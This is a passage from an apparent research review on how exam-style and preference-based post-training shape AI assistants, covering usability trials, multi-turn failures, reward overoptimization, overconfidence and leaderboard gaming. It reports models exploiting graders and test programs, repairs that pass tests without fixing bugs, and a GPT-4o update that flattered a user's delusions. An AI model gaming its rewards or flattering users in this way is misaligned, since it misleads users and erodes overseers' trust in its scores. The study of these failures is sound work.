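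Huan and colleagues also gave each version of the model the same questions, recorded the activity in every layer, reduced it to two dimensions, and measured how far the average had moved from the original model's. On mathematics, it moved by 8.5 after RLVR and 19.2 after SFT. They conclude that RLVR preserves the model's internal representations and that this protects its general abilities. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the average moved almost as far after RLVR (36.9) as after SFT (38.2), even though RLVR improved performance on those tasks and SFT made it much worse, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference in performance.

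If unfamiliar text causes the harm, SFT should transfer better when the solutions resemble the model's own. Hou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from either a copy of the model that had already gone through RLVR or the stronger Qwen3-14B. The copy's solutions led to better transfer, though neither set matched RLVR itself.

The amount of data also mattered. SFT had trained on one correct solution per question, while RLVR generated eight attempts. When SFT used as many solutions as RLVR had, about 138,000 including wrong ones, the two methods transferred about equally well. A mixture of 90% familiar solutions and 10% from the stronger model did even better than RLVR. Most of that mixture came from a model already trained with RLVR, so SFT was partly imitating the results of RLVR, but these experiments still show that poor transfer isn't inherent to SFT.

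Other studies suggest that the gap depends on conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer from mathematics after short training but not after longer training. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR's advantage in reasoning narrowed substantially in models with 32 billion parameters. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics damaged other abilities less than SFT did but improved them only a little.

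Some of the damage from SFT may be a failure to answer in the required form. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, both SFT models scored 0% on HaluEval and on the additional science questions, where random guessing would have scored higher. The models may still have had the knowledge, but a user who asks a simple question and gets pages of reasoning without a usable answer is worse off either way.

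### How RLVR can still remove a behavior

Cheng and colleagues offer an account of how RLVR itself can cause negative transfer. They treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In a simplified mathematical model, RLVR keeps the strategies that the practice problems support most strongly and preserves the original proportions among them:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the strategies that remain.

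Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts, checks every case on 30%, and points out missing information on 20%. If RLVR trains it on problems where algebra and case-checking always work, their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the model stops pointing out missing information. SFT on solutions that use only algebra would raise algebra's share to 100%. RLVR therefore preserves more of the original behavior than SFT, but it can still suppress a behavior that another task requires.

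Real models don't follow this rule exactly. On 240 test questions, the average number of different strategies in 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RLVR, which fits the account. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Training may have made rare strategies common or produced new ones.

Tests that allow many attempts show similar results. RLVR raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt at a MATH-500 problem from 73.0% to 87.1%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 97.8% of the problems at least once and the trained model 96.6%. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. On a harder puzzle called BoxNet, the trained model solved 51% of the problems with 1,024 attempts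 and the original model 34%, so RLVR can also widen the range of problems a model solves in practice.

The example with missing information shows why RLVR can reduce abstention while leaving most other abilities intact. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it matches the hallucination tax and the drop in abstention during Tülu 3's RLVR stage. It also fits the less accurate safety refusals in both of their RLVR models, though the change in Gemma was small.

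Huan and colleagues' tests didn't include unanswerable questions that a model should decline, so they couldn't have detected this harm. After training, a model can stay close to the original on average and still lose a behavior that matters only occasionally. Switching from SFT to RLVR wouldn't prevent that loss.

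## High scores and usefulness to people

The transfer experiments scored models working alone. In everyday use, a person decides what to tell the assistant and what to do with its reply, so even a model that does well alone may be little help. The usability gap measures this difference:

usability gap = score of the model alone − score of people using the model.

A large gap doesn't mean that the model is useless. Its benefit depends on how well people would have done without it:

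benefit = score of people using the model − score of people without it.

If a model scores 90% alone, and people score 70% with it and 40% without it, the usability gap is 20 points and the benefit is 30.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. A licensing exam may be a valid test of medical knowledge but not of whether a chatbot can advise patients. One way to check is to see whether models with higher exam scores also give people more help.

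A gap between an assistant's exam scores and its usefulness to people isn't enough on its own to show that benchmark optimization did harm. The exam may leave out skills that an assistant needs, or users may make mistakes that no assistant could prevent. To show harm, researchers would have to give people two versions of the same assistant, one of them optimized for exams, and find that people did worse with the optimized version.

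### Training on user requests or academic tasks

An early OpenAI experiment came fairly close to this comparison. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of the 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3 on FLAN and T0. These are two large collections of academic tasks with written instructions, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. They also built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using SFT and then preference training, mainly on requests that customers had typed.

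When raters compared how the models answered requests from other customers, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

InstructGPT had preference training, which the other two models lacked. It is fairer to compare them with a version of GPT-3 that had gone through only SFT on user requests. Raters preferred the FLAN model to this version 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% of the time, so the choice of training data mattered even when the method was the same.

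Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, academic collections favor tasks that a program can score, especially classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the collections lacked the variety of what real users type.

Raters scored the FLAN and T0 models higher than plain GPT-3, so training on academic tasks wasn't harmful in itself, but it helped less than training on requests. The test favored the models trained on requests, because the test requests came from the same service as their training data.

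In the same experiment, preference training lowered scores on several academic benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original pretraining text. They wanted to avoid such losses because developers might otherwise prefer models that score better but follow users' intentions less well.

### People seeking medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the usability gap in a randomized trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

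The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the web. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 responses per group and gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

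| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did not measurably differ in choosing the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which would raise a rate of 33% to about 46%.

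The table shows that part of the loss occurred before the model had made a useful suggestion. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message lacked necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

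More of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants weren't good at picking out the relevant ones, which made up only 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed.

The scoring probably exaggerates the usability gap for naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The same rule applied to everyone, so it doesn't explain why the control group did better. Participants were also imagining symptoms rather than feeling them, so they may have been less careful than real patients.

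Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' success, so MedQA had little construct validity as a measure of how well the models helped people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario.

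The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people would do better with them. They didn't vary how the models were trained, so the trial can't show whether exam training contributed to the failures. A doctor would have asked about missing symptoms. Exam training gives a model no practice in doing this, which may explain the failures, but the trial didn't test that.

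### Exam questions as conversations

The MedQA questions differed from the scenarios, which may account for some of the mismatch. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided this problem in *ChatBench* by using the same questions in both settings. They selected 396 questions from MMLU, ran GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on them 50 times each, and had 650 paid participants answer them with and without a chatbot. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer. They couldn't copy and paste the questions into the chat, so they had to type them.

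The table shows accuracy in percent. The models' own scores come from a test in which they could answer freely. Participants with a chatbot could use it right away.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
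| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In high school mathematics, GPT-4o had a usability gap of 15 points but a benefit of 29 points. The gap can also be negative. On moral scenarios, people using Llama scored 23 points higher than Llama alone, but this doesn't show that Llama helped them, because people without it scored 79%.

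GPT-4o outscored Llama by about 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points when people used them, and by 5 when people tried each question themselves before using the models. A buyer who looked only at the models' own scores would overestimate how much more GPT-4o helps, although it was still the better choice on average.

The usual exam format was an even worse guide to how accurate people were when using the models. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, GPT-4o scored only 49% in high school mathematics, while people using it scored 70%. Averaged over both models and all subjects, the letter-only score differed from people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 10 for the free-answer score. A low exam score can therefore also understate how useful a model is.

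Only 34% of conversations resembled the exam, with the participant closely restating the question, receiving an answer and submitting it. The team looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant incorrectly answered a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly every time. The model gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. The participant's first message usually differed from the original question, often because it left out something important.

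Participants also caught mistakes. Those who first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a chatbot's help and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This result is more encouraging than the medical trial's, perhaps because a calculation is easier to check than a diagnosis. The ban on copying questions probably widened the usability gap, but in everyday use people don't usually have a polished question to paste.

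### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tests how models handle benchmark tasks given this way. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-message version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one at a time.

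Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers before the last message, which mentions the melting, will give 3 hours and then have to discard that answer.

The study covered 15 models and 600 tasks, with ten runs per task in each format. A language model played the user. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average when it received the original tasks in a single message. The middle column shows its scores when it received the separate pieces together as a list.

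| Task | Original task | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarizing documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces of a task arrived over several messages. When the pieces arrived together, the models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording of the task explains little of the loss.

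The models became less reliable more than they became less able. For each task, Laban and Hayashi defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model could often still solve a task in its best run, but its worst runs scored about 50 points lower. Models tended to propose full solutions too early, guess at missing details and stick to their earlier answers. Repeating all the earlier information in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it reached with the original tasks.

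One would expect a model trained on complete questions with one reply each to answer too early. But the results don't show that exam-style reinforcement learning in particular is the cause. Reasoning training apparently neither created nor solved the problem, since the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their original scores, about the same as the 62.5% kept by Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary assistant.

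*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. It found that the drop in performance when a task arrived in pieces depended heavily on both the task and the model, and that a higher score on complete tasks didn't mean a smaller drop. Of 2,989 comparisons across five models, 977 showed a clear loss.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were to blame. They replaced those replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some conversations, however, one bad reply mattered a great deal. When the team replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations with a clear loss, at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. Some would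 have improved on a second try anyway, but in a check with one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing replies helped more than rerunning the conversation.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, and letting the model search for documents did not remove it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average rating fell from 75.2 for the first question in a conversation to 59.0 for the third. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank by almost half. Some of these drops may occur because follow-up questions are harder, not because the models lose track of the conversation.

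A serious limitation of the studies with divided tasks is that they rely on simulated users. Bean and colleagues also ran their medical trial with a language model in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Real users may also notice and correct a wrong assumption, or give up before supplying all the facts. The studies with divided tasks are therefore good evidence of how models react to information that arrives gradually, but weaker evidence of how much worse the results are for real users.

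### How well benchmarks predict preferences

Exam scores might still identify the assistants that people like best. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found strong correlations between many standard benchmarks and human ratings. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found much weaker correlations across thousands of open models and tried to strengthen them by weighting some questions more heavily.

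Their score for a model is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M,

where x is the model's result on each question and w is the weight of that question. To learn the weights, they compared pairs of models. For each pair in which model *i* ranks above model *j* in preference, training tries to reduce the penalty

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred model is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind, so questions that preferred models do better on gain weight.

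The team learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the ordinary benchmark average and helpfulness was only 0.15. The new weights raised it to 0.71 and increased the share of pairs in the right order from 54%, barely above chance, to 78%.

The weak and strong correlations can both be real, because the studies can differ in the range of models they compare. When a comparison includes very weak and very strong models, almost any sensible benchmark will rank them in roughly the right order, since models that are better at exams tend to be better at conversation too. Among models of similar ability, differences in tone, length or how closely they follow instructions can matter more than a few exam points. Chang and colleagues found an intermediate case, in which the stronger model still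 did better when people used it, but by a much smaller margin.

Averaging can also hide a useful benchmark among less relevant ones. When Gutierrez and colleagues used only the most predictive of their 52 tasks, the correlation for the largest models was 0.49, more than three times that of the full average. The result also depends on whose preferences count. The team judged answers to IFEval prompts with reward models, which are programs trained to imitate ratings, rather than collecting people's votes. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the new weights achieved a correlation of only 0.33.

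Reweighting therefore shows that existing exams contain information about the preferences of some automatic judges, but not that the questions with high weights measure helpfulness. Those questions might instead identify families of models whose style the judge likes. The method also needs a trustworthy preference ranking to learn from, and anyone who has one needs the benchmark less.

Even a strong correlation between exam scores and real people's ratings across existing models wouldn't guarantee that optimizing for the exam makes an assistant more helpful. The correlation could arise because models with more pretraining compute do better at both exams and conversation. Practice on multiple-choice questions could still raise the exam score and leave conversation unchanged.

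### Code that passes its tests

The same problem occurs in programming. Coding benchmarks usually require only that a program pass their tests, but the maintainers of a software project may reject code that passes every test if it is insecure, hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the project.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites several studies of the gap between high scores and usefulness. Pearce and colleagues found a known type of security weakness in about 40% of the programs they generated with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Dakhel and colleagues found that automatic repairs can pass the available tests without fixing the underlying bug. In both cases, code could pass a test-based benchmark even though a careful maintainer would reject it.

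The 40% figure comes from a 2021 experiment in which Pearce's team deliberately chose programming situations where security mistakes were likely, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary code from today's assistants. Tests can also be too strict, as some were in SWE-bench Verified. A pass rate can therefore overstate or understate how much of a model's code people could use.

The link to training is more direct here than in the medical trial, because developers can use tests as the reward in RLVR. If a secure program and an insecure one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favor the secure one. These studies don't show whether the training makes insecure code more common.

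### A review of benchmark failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj use these coding examples, along with others, to argue that benchmarks systematically fail to measure usefulness. They identify three recurring problems. A score may replace the quality that matters, as when software is judged good because it passes tests. Success with an assistant may hide a later loss, as when students finish their homework with its help but can't do similar work alone. And a good average may hide poor results for a particular group, such as weaker students.

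These distinctions are useful, but the collection is weak evidence of how common the problems are. The paper gives no rule for how the authors searched for cases or decided which to include. It reports 28 cases in the abstract, 25 in the main text and 24 in its table heading. Since the authors looked for failures, the collection can't show how often a high score correctly identifies a useful system.

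Several cases also have little to do with AI assistants, such as COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and the alarms on hospital heart monitors. Others are warnings rather than observed failures. The case about AI summaries, for example, relies on older research about memory to suggest that they could make students remember less. The main text reports that a hospital system for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases, but the table reports that outside testing found high or reasonable performance.

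The review's proposal for measuring usefulness is stronger than its survey of failures. Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as

utility = what a person can do after using the system − what the person could do before.

They recommend comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, reporting results separately for different groups, and testing people again later without the AI. Their main example, a coding assistant that helps senior engineers but harms junior ones, is hypothetical. Chang and colleagues had already made the three-way comparison with real people, and Bean and colleagues did so for medical decisions. Neither team retested participants without the chatbot, so their results measure immediate help, not whether people learned from the assistant or came to depend on it.

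## Whether exam scores are the cause or any training target would do the same

RLVR can make a model stop admitting ignorance, but other training targets may have the same effect. Any reward that only approximates what users need could distort a model's behavior, including a reward for pleasing them. If so, developers who replaced exam scores with user ratings would still distort the model's behavior, but in a different way.

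### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart was describing a regularity that held before anyone relied on it. Models with high exam scores usually do other things well too, so an exam score can be a good measure until developers train for it. A poor measure was never linked to other abilities in this way. In the randomized trial of medical advice, scores on licensing-exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots, which could be true even if nobody had ever trained for the exam. Developers should replace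 a poor measure, but they can keep a good one if they train for it less.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to describe how a good measure can fail under pressure:

- Scores contain random error, so the highest score is partly luck.
- A pattern may hold only within a certain range. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse beyond it, but a reward model that has seen only short answers will keep rewarding length.
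- The measure may follow a by-product of quality. Well-informed answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't add information.
- The model may manipulate the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this, but Lambert reports that models now exploit graders and test programs in RLVR.

Luck alone doesn't make an assistant worse. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent random error, both normally distributed. The share of a score gain that is real is then, on average,

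variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the variance in quality is three times the variance in error, three-quarters of the gain in score is real. Selecting for the score exaggerates progress, but quality still rises. Quality would decline only if one of the other failures occurred.

### A measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used the smaller models' scores to select answers or to train a model to produce higher-scoring ones, and then scored the results with the large model.

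In the simplest version, a language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The large model's rating followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the original model would give. For this method, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

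With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the rating peaks when d = 2, at a gain of 1. Keeping the best of about 150 answers gives this value of d. Keeping the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and reduces the gain to 0.75, although the smaller model's score is still rising.

The team chose the form of the curve using up to 1,000 answers per question and then tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models made the decline gentler, so a better measure can tolerate more optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same pattern in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model.

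Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. A model that has memorized leaked questions does worse on new questions of the same kind. An over-optimized model earns high rewards on new questions too, but the rewards no longer reflect what users want.

The curve describes training on a learned reward that imitates human preferences. RLVR checks answers against a key, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The key still leaves out much of what users need. However, this experiment can't show whether exam training has a similar turning point, or where it would be.

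### Preference training also favors confidence

Preference training could make a model overconfident even if exam scores were never a target. A rater who doesn't know the date of a treaty may prefer "It was signed in 1921" to "I think 1921, but I'm not sure". *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose the confident reply because it seems better and more complete.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers that were identical except for their stated confidence, which was 0–3 in one copy and 7–10 in the other. The reward models consistently favored the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. On a common-sense test, two open models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before.

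The effect on calibration was less clear. The paper reports that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but its main table shows a lower calibration error for Llama 3 8B in nine of 12 comparisons and little change for Mistral 7B. Better accuracy explains part of Llama's lower error. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55% to 74%, closer to its stated confidence, which was already near 100%.

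Leng and colleagues then taught a reward model to prefer low stated confidence for bad answers. On GSM8K, Llama trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than Llama trained on the same prompts with an ordinary one. Scores on two tests of open-ended requests stayed about the same or rose slightly. Preference rewards can therefore shape a model's stated confidence, just as exam rewards can shape how often it abstains.

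In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers to which each model assigned an average per-token probability of at least 95%. The pretrained models gave 38 to 104 such answers each, and the post-trained models gave 560 to 2,061. The exact increases are uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. For Qwen3-8B, one shows a 35-fold increase and the other a tenfold increase.

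The chat format accounted for some of the increase, but without it the count was still 4 to 14 times as high as before post-training. In the Tülu 3 family, the count rose from 258 after SFT to 621 after preference training, so the preference stage seems to have added a large share. When ten more answers to each question were sampled, the models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Asking twice and checking for agreement, which reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA, would therefore miss many of these errors.

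Huang and colleagues also changed the preference training itself. Standard DPO keeps widening the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers. When they limited that gap, Mistral-7B produced up to 35.3% fewer near-certain wrong answers, with similar scores on general reasoning. Some overconfidence evidently comes from how strongly training favors the preferred answers, as well as from which answers it favors.

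### Separating the target from the training method

Exam training and preference training usually differ in method as well as in what they reward. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) held the target roughly constant by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven benchmark tasks with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. For DPO, the preferred answers were the correct ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
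|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exam material greatly improved both confidence measures, so training on exam questions doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident. The other two methods left the model much worse calibrated than SFT did.

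The paper concludes that rewards degrade calibration, but both reward-based versions had a lower calibration error than the starting model. That model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration. All three versions were also trained to judge their own answers, which ordinary exam training doesn't include.

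*Forward versus Backward* (2026) also used DPO with pairs labeled by correctness. When checking its own work, the original model flagged 67.8% of its errors, compared with 44.7% and 46.3% for two trained versions. Preference-style training can therefore make a model less likely to admit a mistake even when the reward doesn't depend on human taste.

The two targets should still affect behavior differently. An exam reward discourages abstention but doesn't depend on tone, since "certainly 1921" and "probably 1921" earn the same points. A preference reward can favor "certainly 1921" even when the date is right in both answers. The exam reward is therefore the more likely cause if training eliminates abstentions but not expressions of doubt, while the preference reward is more likely if training removes "probably" from answers and the abstention rate stays the same.

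Answer probabilities are less useful for this purpose because both rewards push a model toward its most probable answer. The released stages of Tülu 3 fit the predicted difference, since abstention mostly rose during preference training and fell during RLVR. But the stages came in a fixed order, and RLVR may act differently on a model that hasn't had preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame both kinds of reward and say calibration will keep getting worse as long as developers don't measure it.

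### Competing for votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, rates models by users' votes between two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

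The researchers tried this themselves. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from testing more variants, but gives it as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

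LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It also promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

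LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation doesn't distinguish picking a lucky variant from picking a better one, and that a benchmark should help developers pick the better one. New votes correct for luck, but they don't change which variant the developer released, and "better" here means better at winning votes. Willison points out that letting companies quietly drop their lower scores encourages them to game the system. This incentive is much like the one in the leaderboard game.

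*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena examples thus raised the target score without helping on an exam, while critics of exam practice say it raises exam scores without helping users. LMArena notes that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not apply to real votes. Because the prompts came from users, some of the gain may be real helpfulness.

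### Llama 4 and the version for voters

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement cited an LMArena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*). That rating put the experimental version in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, though the gaps between models are often marginal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Lambert describes the experimental version's answers as long, full of emoji and relentlessly enthusiastic, while the released model had a reasonable tone.

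According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on benchmarks. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and then changed its policies.

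The two versions show how much a developer can change a model's manner to win votes. But Meta didn't publish how their training differed, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. People who downloaded Maverick didn't get the version with the emoji, so the harm to them was a misleading rating rather than a worse assistant.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to users on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it on April 28 because the model agreed with almost anything. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

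Lambert, summarizing OpenAI's account, writes that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users who compared versions preferred the new one. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release.

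OpenAI's update that made its assistant flatter users is the clearest case of harm from a training target in a widely used assistant, and the target was approval. Exam scores didn't reveal the problem, but they apparently didn't cause it. User ratings didn't reveal it either, because people liked the flattering version in short comparisons. The evidence that training for approval caused the flattery is OpenAI's own account, and the update may have changed other things as well.

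Developers sometimes have to choose between exam scores and approval from human or model judges. Lambert quotes a 2023 report on Qwen in which DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint of their open model that scored higher in mathematics, code and reasoning, rather than the ones that did best on chat tests judged by a model.

| | Exam scores | Approval |
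|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | A final answer that matches the key | A reply that users, raters or a reward model prefer |
| Distortion observed | Fewer abstentions, invented assumptions | Stated overconfidence, flattery, replies styled to win votes |
| How it shows | The model answers questions that lack necessary information | The reward rises with stated confidence even when the answer is bad; GPT-4o endorsed users' delusions |
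| Strength of the evidence | Strong in small models, where researchers changed the reward; indirect for leading assistants | Strong for the bias of reward models, mixed for calibration; one major public case, based on the developer's account |

Preference training encourages long answers because raters tend to see them as thorough. RLVR often encourages them too, so you can't tell from length alone which reward produced an answer.

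### An experiment that could settle the cause

A decisive experiment would start with copies of one base model and give them all the same supervised fine-tuning. One group of copies would then train on an exam reward, another on a preference reward and a third on a mixture of the two, while a control group would get no further training. The three trained groups would use the same algorithm, number of practice answers and amount of compute.

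The exam group and the preference group should train on the same questions with known answers, with the answer key used to grade the first and a preference model to grade the second. If one group trained on contest problems and the other on emails, any difference could come from the subject matter. Another preference group could train on everyday requests, which have no answer key. Researchers should save several checkpoints from each run, since they can't detect a rise followed by a fall from only one. They should also repeat the runs with different base models, because Qwen and Gemma responded differently to the same mathematics training.

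Ordinary people would then use randomly assigned versions for their own requests over several weeks, without knowing which they had. Their ratings can't be the main result, because one group of models would have been trained for approval. Independent assessors should check whether people got correct information, noticed the assistant's mistakes and finished their tasks. Some tasks should lack a necessary fact, such as a patient's weight.

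If exam scores specifically cause the problem, the exam group should do worse than the control group on measures where the preference group does not. If any imperfect training target causes problems, the exam and preference groups should both eventually get worse, but in different ways. The exam group might also help people more overall, despite abstaining less, because its knowledge or reasoning is better.

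The study would have to be large. Suppose 55% of people succeed with one version and 60% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

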